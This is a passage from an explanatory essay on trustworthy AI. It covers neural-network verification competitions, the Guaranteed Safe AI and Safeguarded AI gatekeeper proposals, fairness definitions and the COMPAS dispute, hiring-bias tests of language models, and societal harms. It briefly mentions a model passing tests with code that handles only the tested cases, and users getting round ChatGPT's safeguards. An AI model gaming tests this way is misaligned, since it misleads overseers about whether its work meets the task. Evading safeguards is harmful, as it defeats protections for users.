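One remedy is for the vendor to divide the range of x1 into four equal pieces and repeat the calculation for each. Every piece gives [−0.25, 0.25], which proves the claim. But each additional input split this way multiplies the number of pieces by four. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and splitting them all would create far more pieces than there are atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools therefore have to split ranges selectively.

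Another remedy is to keep track of formulas as well as ranges, so that x1 cancels out. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one version, which uses shapes called zonotopes to record how different values depend on the same underlying quantities. Zonotopes are exact for the steps of a network that only add values or multiply them by fixed numbers, so the tool approximates only at steps such as ReLU. No known method is both complete and fast for every network. The problem is "NP-hard", so most computer scientists expect the worst cases to take impractically long, and tools for large networks are usually incomplete.

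### How far verification of neural networks has come

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before.

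The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formulas with splitting. It solved 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also solved all 245 problems in a second track. The table gives some of its main-track results. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Type of network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
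|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

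The 94% is not a general success rate for verification, because researchers propose the problems knowing roughly what the tools can do, and almost a third of the main track consists of the tiny sentence classifiers.

A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGG16 but left 77 unsolved for vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. The unsolved problems matter because today's language models are also transformers. ACT, a lower-ranked tool, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and nobody produced a counterexample to any of them. But ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, so its transformer results need confirmation.

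Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One such network correctly classified 83.5% of ordinary test images. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would still be right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Wing had this kind of trade-off between accuracy and other properties in mind.

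Verification tools are themselves software and have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers. The winner gave one, on a set of problems that its own developers had designed to expose faulty tools. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a property that holds in theory could fail narrowly on a real machine. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to back up its successes with a proof that a separate program can check.

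Verification of language models is at a much earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The researchers' method could certify one kind of claim about how the model's second layer directs its attention among the words. It succeeded in 47.9% of 480 cases, and only for extremely small changes to the input. A method based on an earlier version of the winning tool's technique succeeded in 0.2%. Certifying these claims does not show whether the model's answers are safe.

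Proving something about every possible text is harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or parts of words allows about 10^47 different sequences of ten. A tool that can only observe a model's answers might have to try them all. The paper concludes that verification needs inputs with a definite structure, such as texts that follow a fixed grammar. Verification might be possible for an agent that reads standard medicine orders, but not for a chatbot that accepts anything a user types.

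### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 Wing joined 16 other researchers in a much more ambitious proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of the most dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, and they name Wing's 2021 article as a central example of their approach. The guarantee needs three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
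- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

For the hospital agent, the world model might predict how much of a drug builds up in a patient's blood, given the dose and the patient's age, weight and kidney function. The specification might require the chance of reaching a toxic level to stay below 1 in 100,000. The verifier would reject the standard dose for someone with failing kidneys. But if the patient also took a herbal remedy that slowed the drug's removal, and the world model did not include such remedies, the verifier could approve a dangerous dose.

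Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in very capable AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of theory, but the builders of a general-purpose assistant would have to predict how people respond to advice rather than how steel responds to weight.

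The proposal acknowledges that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to define formally. It suggests using several specifications at once, or defining harm separately for each use. It also allows weaker guarantees than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Their definition still requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof establishes facts about symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world detailed enough for the most serious threats. Proving a DNA sequence harmless, for instance, would require a nearly complete model of the human body. This objection is strong against guarantees for general-purpose AI but much weaker for a power grid or a pain-relief machine, where engineers already have good models of the relevant physics or biology and can leave a margin for error.

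Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by David Dalrymple. It aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities.

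*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme, moves the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, now the programme's director, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had earlier suggested a formally verified firewall as a test case.

In Wing's notation, M has changed from the AI system to the software that AI helps to write. This is a retreat from guaranteeing the behaviour of AI itself, but it could still make AI safer, because verified software around an agent would limit what the agent could do even if nobody could prove anything about the agent.

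### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to verifying ordinary software has been the work required. In 2009, researchers in Australia verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with a crew aboard, but that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with the size of the software.

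AI can reduce this cost without anyone having to trust it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called a kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects false steps, whether they come from an AI system or a mathematician. Dalrymple adds in the ARIA interview that proofs are harder to cheat on than tests. A model can pass a set of tests by writing code that handles only those cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

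AI systems have improved quickly at this work. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that its AlphaProof system had proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave general-purpose language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those models are now more than a year old, and their successors are much better at mathematics and programming.

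In a more recent example, Vibecheck, a tool that two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second in the 2026 verification competition. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems and, unlike the winner, gave no wrong or unsupported answers. The competition tested Vibecheck only on particular problems, so the result does not make it verified software. But it suggests that AI can make verification tools, as well as proofs, less work to produce.

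In both 2025 examples, the systems began with a precise statement of what to prove. For the Olympiad, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. If they had mistranslated one, AlphaProof could have produced a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks an AI system for dose-calculating software and a proof that "no dose exceeds the limit for that drug". Software that always proposes a dose of zero meets this specification. The hospital could add that every dose must be large enough to work, but then someone has to define "large enough" for each drug and patient. If the hospital's table lists one drug's limit in milligrams instead of micrograms, the software could propose a thousandfold overdose, and the kernel would accept the proof. None of these errors would be prevented even if producing the proof took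 no effort.

AI can help to write specifications too. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) describes a tool for checking blockchain software, in which the language model GPT-4o drafts formal models and a separate program, Z3, tests them. Without a step that automatically repaired faulty drafts, the tool's detection rate fell from 91.6% to 66.3%. Many of the drafts failed because of slips such as a missing declaration, which software can find by itself. A table in the wrong units contains no such slip, so somebody who knows the right dose has to find the error.

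As proofs become easier to produce, people will have to rely on them more and will check fewer of them by hand. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine them, for instance by showing surprising cases that a specification permits. A doctor who saw "dose: 0 mg" among the permitted results would notice the problem at once. She also asks how the people affected by a specification could help set it, which is a question about legitimacy that people cannot settle with a proof assistant.

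### What cannot be formalised

Wing acknowledges the main limit of her approach, which is that verification "will be limited to what can be formalized". Researchers have formal definitions of robustness and of one kind of privacy, and several of fairness. She doubts that anyone will ever fully formalise transparency or ethics. For such properties, she suggests that law, policy and social norms could provide the context in which engineers can ask a question with a formal answer.

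Wing's 2024 talk applies the principle of respect for persons, from American guidelines on research involving people, to AI. For example, she says that people should always know when they are talking to a chatbot. She does not work through an example of how such a norm can lead to a law and then to a property that a tool can check, but the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition provide one. Their designers cite EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. They trained one small network to recognise when a user asks "are you a robot?" in many different wordings, and another to recognise questions in medical conversations.

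The check was useful because the winning tool found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 problems for the two networks. But the property covers only a small part of the norm. Another AI model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify the network for every combination in a region around the known wordings. Some of those combinations may not match any real sentence, and a new wording may fall outside the region. Even if the classifier always recognised the question, the chatbot would still have to answer it honestly, and a user who never asked might never find out.

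Law can supply context only when it is specific. The EU's AI Act will require the ranking program to have a suitable level of accuracy, but a tool cannot verify this until one of the missing standards specifies how much accuracy is suitable, and on which applicants. Where the law does not specify P and D, the vendor would normally choose them, and might choose a property that its program already satisfies.

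Wing defines trustworthy AI broadly, to include accountability and the ethical use of a system's results. Formal verification, the method she develops in most detail, is narrow because it can establish only properties that someone has stated mathematically, and for neural networks it has so far worked mainly on robustness. She calls formal methods "only one approach", lists testing, monitoring and reviews of code and data as others, and wants researchers to study social welfare, morality and law as well.

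Her article leaves open who should translate a social norm into the property P, and what should happen when people disagree about the translation. An engineer might prove that the ranking program never changes its decision because of an applicant's name. An applicant who had taken five years off to care for a parent could accept that proof and still object that the program marks applicants down for gaps in employment. To get a requirement about gaps added to the specification, she would have to persuade the vendor, a regulator or a court.

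## Fairness: a property with several conflicting definitions

If the applicant with the five-year gap succeeds and the vendor agrees to make its ranking program fair, the vendor still has to decide what "fair" means. Shneiderman recommends testing for bias. Wing includes fairness in her list of properties but notes that some reasonable definitions of it are incompatible.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that hiding applicants' sex and race from a program does not ensure fairness, because other details reveal the same information. A program that never sees an applicant's sex can still learn to mark down graduates of women's colleges. Researchers therefore compare how a system treats different groups.

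### Five definitions

Much of this research concerns tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Below, Y = 1 means a person reoffends, Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags the person as high-risk, S is the person's risk score, and A and B are two groups. P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the tool flags.

- Demographic parity: the tool flags the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B).
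- Equalised odds: the tool flags the same share of each group's reoffenders, and the same share of each group's non-reoffenders. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and y = 0.
- Equal predictive value, or predictive parity: among the people the tool flags, the same share of each group reoffends. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B).
- Calibration: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s.
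- Individual fairness: the tool treats similar people similarly. D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d measures how much persons x and y differ in ways relevant to the task, and D measures how differently the tool, M, treats them.

Individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. If a measure d puts the difference between two job applicants at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Choosing d is hard because the applicant and the vendor disagree about questions such as whether a five-year gap makes two applicants relevantly different. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would usually impose d or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public.

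Demographic parity is the easiest of the five to check, but an employer could satisfy it by interviewing the best-qualified men and an equal share of women picked at random. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever one group reoffends more than the other. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds partly because a tool that predicts perfectly always satisfies it. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the good outcome. For the ranking program, these are the applicants who would do the job well.

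### Why one tool cannot satisfy them all

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and that 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
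| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |

The tool has equal predictive value for the two groups, but it is four times as likely to flag a harmless person in group A as one in group B, so it fails equalised odds. It also fails demographic parity, since it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B.

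Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that explains the gap:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders the tool wrongly flags, and p is the group's base rate, the share who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. For group A, the formula gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, which differs only in p, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

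An engineer can equalise the rates of wrongful flags, but only by catching fewer reoffenders or lowering the tool's predictive value. To bring group A's rate down to 5% at the same predictive value, the tool could catch only 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders. To bring group B's rate up to 20% while still catching 160 reoffenders, it would have to flag 120 more harmless people, which would lower its predictive value in that group to 50%.

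Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores. They set three conditions:

1. Scores mean what they say in both groups, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
2. Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
3. Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

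All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Even if the conditions need to hold only approximately, the data must still come close to one of these two cases. The result also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing the tool with a judge would not remove the conflict.

Chouldechova's formula allows one more exception. If a tool never flags someone who would not reoffend, PPV is 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, even if the tool misses some reoffenders. But if it misses 20% of them in each group, 100 of the 600 unflagged people in group A reoffend (17%), compared with 40 of the 840 in group B (5%). A low score then corresponds to a different risk in each group, so calibration fails, as Kleinberg's result requires.

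A more accurate tool can still reduce the conflict. If the tool in the example were right about 90% of the people it flagged, it would wrongly flag about 9% of harmless people in group A and 2% in group B. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 7. A developer therefore can't attribute all of a large gap to the mathematical conflict between definitions.

### The COMPAS dispute

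The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. It checked whether police arrested each person for a new offence within two years. The table uses counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a score of 5 or more as a flag.

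| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Share flagged, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, because it wrongly flagged them almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the tool had equal predictive value, since 63% and 59% are close. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also analysed ProPublica's data and found no sign that the scores predicted differently by race.

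The two sides were measuring different things, and both had their main figures right. Chouldechova points out that with base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal predictive value for both groups must have unequal error rates.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as flags, which raised the number of wrongful flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. But it also mistakenly states that white defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, whereas ProPublica's own figures are 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

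The data have problems too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data sets, which inflated the base rates but did not affect the error rates at the centre of its story. A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a tool can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how often Black defendants commit crimes.

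A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is the score's predictive value. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Both concerns are reasonable, and no further analysis of Broward County's records would show which measure should come first.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to the way both sides framed the problem. Computer scientists routinely use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to whole systems, such as courts and workplaces, so describing a model as fair by itself is an "abstraction error". They identify five traps:

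- Framing: engineers test the model but leave out the people who act on its output.
- Portability: they reuse a method from one setting, such as hiring, in another where different things matter.
- Formalism: they treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness.
- Ripple effects: they overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- Solutionism: they never consider that the best answer might not involve technology.

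Suppose a risk tool wrongly flags 10% of the harmless people in each group. Judges then detain everyone it flags in group A but release half of those it flags in group B. They wrongly detain 10% of harmless people in group A and 5% in group B, although the tool still passes a test for equal false positive rates. This can happen in practice. Green presents evidence that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

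The formalism trap is harder to avoid by collecting more data, because the law often judges how someone reached a decision. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but might lawfully fire the same worker for another reason, with an identical outcome. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline used by American regulators, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of another's is evidence of discrimination. An employer that interviewed 30% of men and 21% of women would fail, since 21 is 70% of 30. In a legal case, the employer can then argue that its selection test is relevant to the job, and the applicant can reply that an equally good test would exclude fewer women. An engineer who programs in only the 80% threshold leaves out both of these arguments.

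Hardt and colleagues concede a similar limit in their own tests, which use only the prediction, the outcome and the person's group. They prove that two situations can produce identical results on such tests even if people would judge one fair and the other unfair.

These arguments show that a fair model is not enough for a fair outcome. Testing the model is still useful, since a recruiter who starts from a biased ranking will find it harder to be fair. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision, along with the technical ones. The employer could compare how many men and women the ranking program recommends with how many the recruiter then interviews, to find where any difference between men and women arises.

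### The case for writing definitions down

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, accept much of this criticism but defend formal definitions. An employer who promises to hire "the most qualified applicant" can mean almost anything. To build a program that ranks applicants, someone has to choose what counts as good performance, such as first-year sales, a manager's rating or staying for three years. Each choice favours different people, and defining it formally gives others something to challenge, which they lack when a manager makes the same choice by instinct.

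In their example, some pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss any hearing, which people often do because they have no transport or confuse the date. The legal concerns at a bail hearing are narrower, mainly that the defendant will flee or hurt someone. Critics can identify this mismatch because the tools' designers had to specify what the tools predict.

Abebe and colleagues also see fairness definitions mainly as ways to diagnose problems, and they warn that a diagnostic can become a target. Some employers, for instance, now enforce the four-fifths rule strictly while neglecting other kinds of discrimination. A good diagnosis can also leave the cause untouched. Equalising a university's offers of admission, for example, does not improve poor teaching in applicants' schools.

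The defence is strongest when outsiders can see the definition. A court system that publishes what its tool predicts gives defendants' lawyers something specific to dispute. A vendor that records its fairness definition in a confidential specification has made an explicit choice, but rejected applicants are no more able to contest it than they would be a manager's instinct.

### Testing language models on job applications

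Some of the definitions are hard to use in hiring. For example, an employer cannot check equalised odds without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. Testers therefore usually compare selection rates, or change the name on an application and see whether the result changes. The second test is a simple check of individual fairness, in which d is 0 for two applications that differ only in the name.

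Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, ran a large test of this kind. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same across versions. Five language models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated a salary for every version. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and recruiter.

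Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers had described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied the descriptions separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Whether that remainder is unfair depends on d. An employer might consider decisiveness relevant to pay, while an applicant might reply that a woman with the same record would have been just as decisive.

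Whether a model appears fair also depends on which output the tester examines. The same models that estimated higher salaries for men showed only a slight tendency to recommend more managerial jobs for them. Earlier studies also differ on which gender models favour. Keita and colleagues cite one in which a model scoring about 361,000 résumés favoured women. The five models they tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are much older than today's leading models, so the size of the gap may be different in newer ones.

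Asking a model for its opinions is a poor substitute for such tests. *BiasLab* (2026) questioned ten models in 12 languages and found that all of them favoured older workers and considered candidates with employment gaps equally capable. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose which of two applicants to call for an interview. They changed one applicant's name and graduation date, and the models generally preferred younger people. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different models, but an employer has more reason to care about a model's choices than its opinions.

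Bone and colleagues also compared each model before and after post-training, the later training stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. It also lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones. Eight of the ten models showed a drop.

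They then counted the applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected. If each model had independently rejected a random half of the applicants, this would have happened to about 1%. The actual figure was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after. Most of the increase came from models agreeing about qualifications, which may be good for each employer. But the figure was higher for older applicants (20.1%) than for younger ones (14.5%). An applicant rejected by one biased manager can apply elsewhere, but that helps much less if other employers use models with the same bias.

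A vendor testing only its own program would not find this pattern, so Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how much different firms' biases overlap. Current audits are narrower. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits examine one tool at a time and compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. They do not have to cover age, the largest source of unequal exclusion that Bone and colleagues found.

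### Which definition should govern

Engineers can establish which definitions a program satisfies, for which groups and on which data. They can also calculate which errors would increase, and by how much, if it had to satisfy a different one. For the tool in the worked example, an engineer could tell a court that equalising wrongful flags would mean either missing 300 more reoffenders in group A or flagging 120 more harmless people in group B. This is useful information that the court is unlikely to get any other way.

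The engineer cannot calculate which of these errors is worse. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a definition. The answer also changes with the setting. An employer that wrongly invites someone to an interview loses an hour, but a court that wrongly flags someone may keep a harmless person in jail. A sensible policy could therefore prioritise avoiding different errors in each case.

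The law may restrict how engineers meet a chosen definition of fairness. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by adjusting a finished model's decisions, often with a different cut-off score for each group. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. The vendor of the ranking program might have to retrain its model instead, or accept that it cannot fully satisfy the definition.

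Vendors can call a product "fair" or "tested for bias" without addressing the conflict between definitions of fairness. An employer considering such a product should ask which definition the vendor used, who chose it, which groups the vendor compared, and which other definitions the product does not meet.

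## Societal concerns that engineering definitions leave out

People could have good reasons to object to the ranking program even if its vendor answered all these questions well and the program was reliable, safe and easy for recruiters to control. Engineers usually test one system at a time, against the function its owner wants and from the point of view of its users. Such tests can miss a harmful purpose, burdens on people who never use the system, and harm that appears only when many small effects add up. They also do not show whether the people affected had any say.

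### A disputed purpose

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found photographs of Glukhin on Telegram, identified him and arrested him at an underground station a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a demonstration. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. The judges called face recognition "highly intrusive" and warned that using it to arrest peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting.

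The police had identified the man correctly, so an accuracy test would have found nothing wrong. More accurate software would only have made protesters easier to find in Moscow, which by September 2020 had live face recognition on all its roughly 175,000 surveillance cameras.

How the police found him is less certain. They mentioned only "operational-search activities" in their report, while Glukhin said officers told him that the underground's cameras had recognised him. The Court accepted that the police had used face recognition.

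People also disagree about when the police may use facial recognition. Cocito (2024) points out that the Court in *Glukhin v. Russia* did not rule it out where detailed rules and safeguards exist. The cameras used to find a protester could also find a missing child. The software does the same job in both cases, so testing it cannot show which use is legitimate.

### Costs to people who are not users

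In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines. People living nearby complained about air pollution, which could affect them whether or not they used xAI's chatbot. In June 2025 testers hired by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but environmental lawyers objected that the tests had left out ozone, a main ingredient of smog. Testing the chatbot would not have revealed any effect the turbines had on residents' health.

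Song generators may cost musicians income. A study for CISAC, which represents organisations that collect royalties for creators, estimated that AI puts nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. The French streaming service Deezer, which took part in the study, cites it in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) but calls the effect on artists' royalties on its own platform "minimal".

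Both statements could be true. Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams. In 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, which typically means someone used software to play tracks repeatedly and collect royalties. If Deezer removes all the fraudulent streams, AI tracks keep roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of the total. The CISAC figure is a forecast of revenue "at risk" in a much larger market, not a measure of revenue already lost. CISAC's members also have an interest in drawing attention to the danger.

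### Harm that appears only in aggregate

A single AI-generated song is unlikely to hurt anyone, but large numbers of them may make it harder for new musicians to be discovered. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reported in October that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In April the figure was about 75,000, up from 10,000 just over a year earlier, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). If each track lasts three minutes, one day's uploads would take about six months to play. In a survey for Deezer, 97% of people could not tell AI-generated music from a real song.

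A song generator works as intended if it produces a pleasant track on request. Its developer could test a million tracks without finding a failure and still not know how many tracks other companies' tools will add to the supply of music.

This example is debatable evidence that a system can cause harm while working as designed. Deezer believes that most people who upload these tracks do so to commit fraud, and a fraudulent track does some harm by itself. The harm done by the other tracks is hard to judge from the small number of streams, because Deezer keeps AI-generated music out of its recommendations and nobody knows how many people would otherwise hear it. Deezer also sells its detection software, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

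The remedies have come from the platform, which can see the total. Deezer removed more than 42 million AI-generated tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, and plans to let users exclude them from searches. This can also harm a few human musicians. Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks, so on a day when 90,000 such tracks arrived, up to nine could lose their place in the recommendations.

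### People who have no say

London's Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition on fixed cameras in Croydon for six months. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, was sentenced to two years in prison. The police judged the results good enough to plan cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

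Nobody asked passers-by whether they agreed to facial recognition. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using it until Parliament passes a law on it, and Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the Met is "rushing ahead" without regulation. A passer-by has less choice than a user, who can stop using a product. A Croydon resident would have to know where the cameras were and take another street to avoid them.

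Londoners have some influence, since they elect a mayor who oversees the police. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court found that the force's policy restricts where and why officers may use face recognition, and whom they may look for. Officers must consider whether each use would discourage lawful protest. The software immediately deletes a person's biometric data if it finds no match.

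Shaun Thompson, who brought the case with Big Brother Watch's director, also complained that he had been misidentified. In 2024 the system matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Engineers would count the match as an error, and better software might have prevented it, but it would not have given other people in the street more say over being scanned.

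### When each user has their own agent

AI agents can harm a group even when every member is a user and every agent is trying to help. Suppose four researchers, each with their own agent, share an overnight budget of 100 units of computing. Each has a job that needs 40 units and is worthless unless it finishes. An agent that waits may get nothing for its user, so all four start at once. The budget runs out when each job has had 25 units, and nobody gets a result. One agent serving all four researchers could have finished two jobs and told the other two to wait until the next night.

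Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested situations like this in 77 simulated scenarios. They compared a single agent serving all users to teams in which each user had their own agent. They used up to five models in each of four settings and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

The table shows results for two models in three of the settings. The agents in these teams could send one another messages or comments.

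| Shared resource | What the score measures | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
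| Clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

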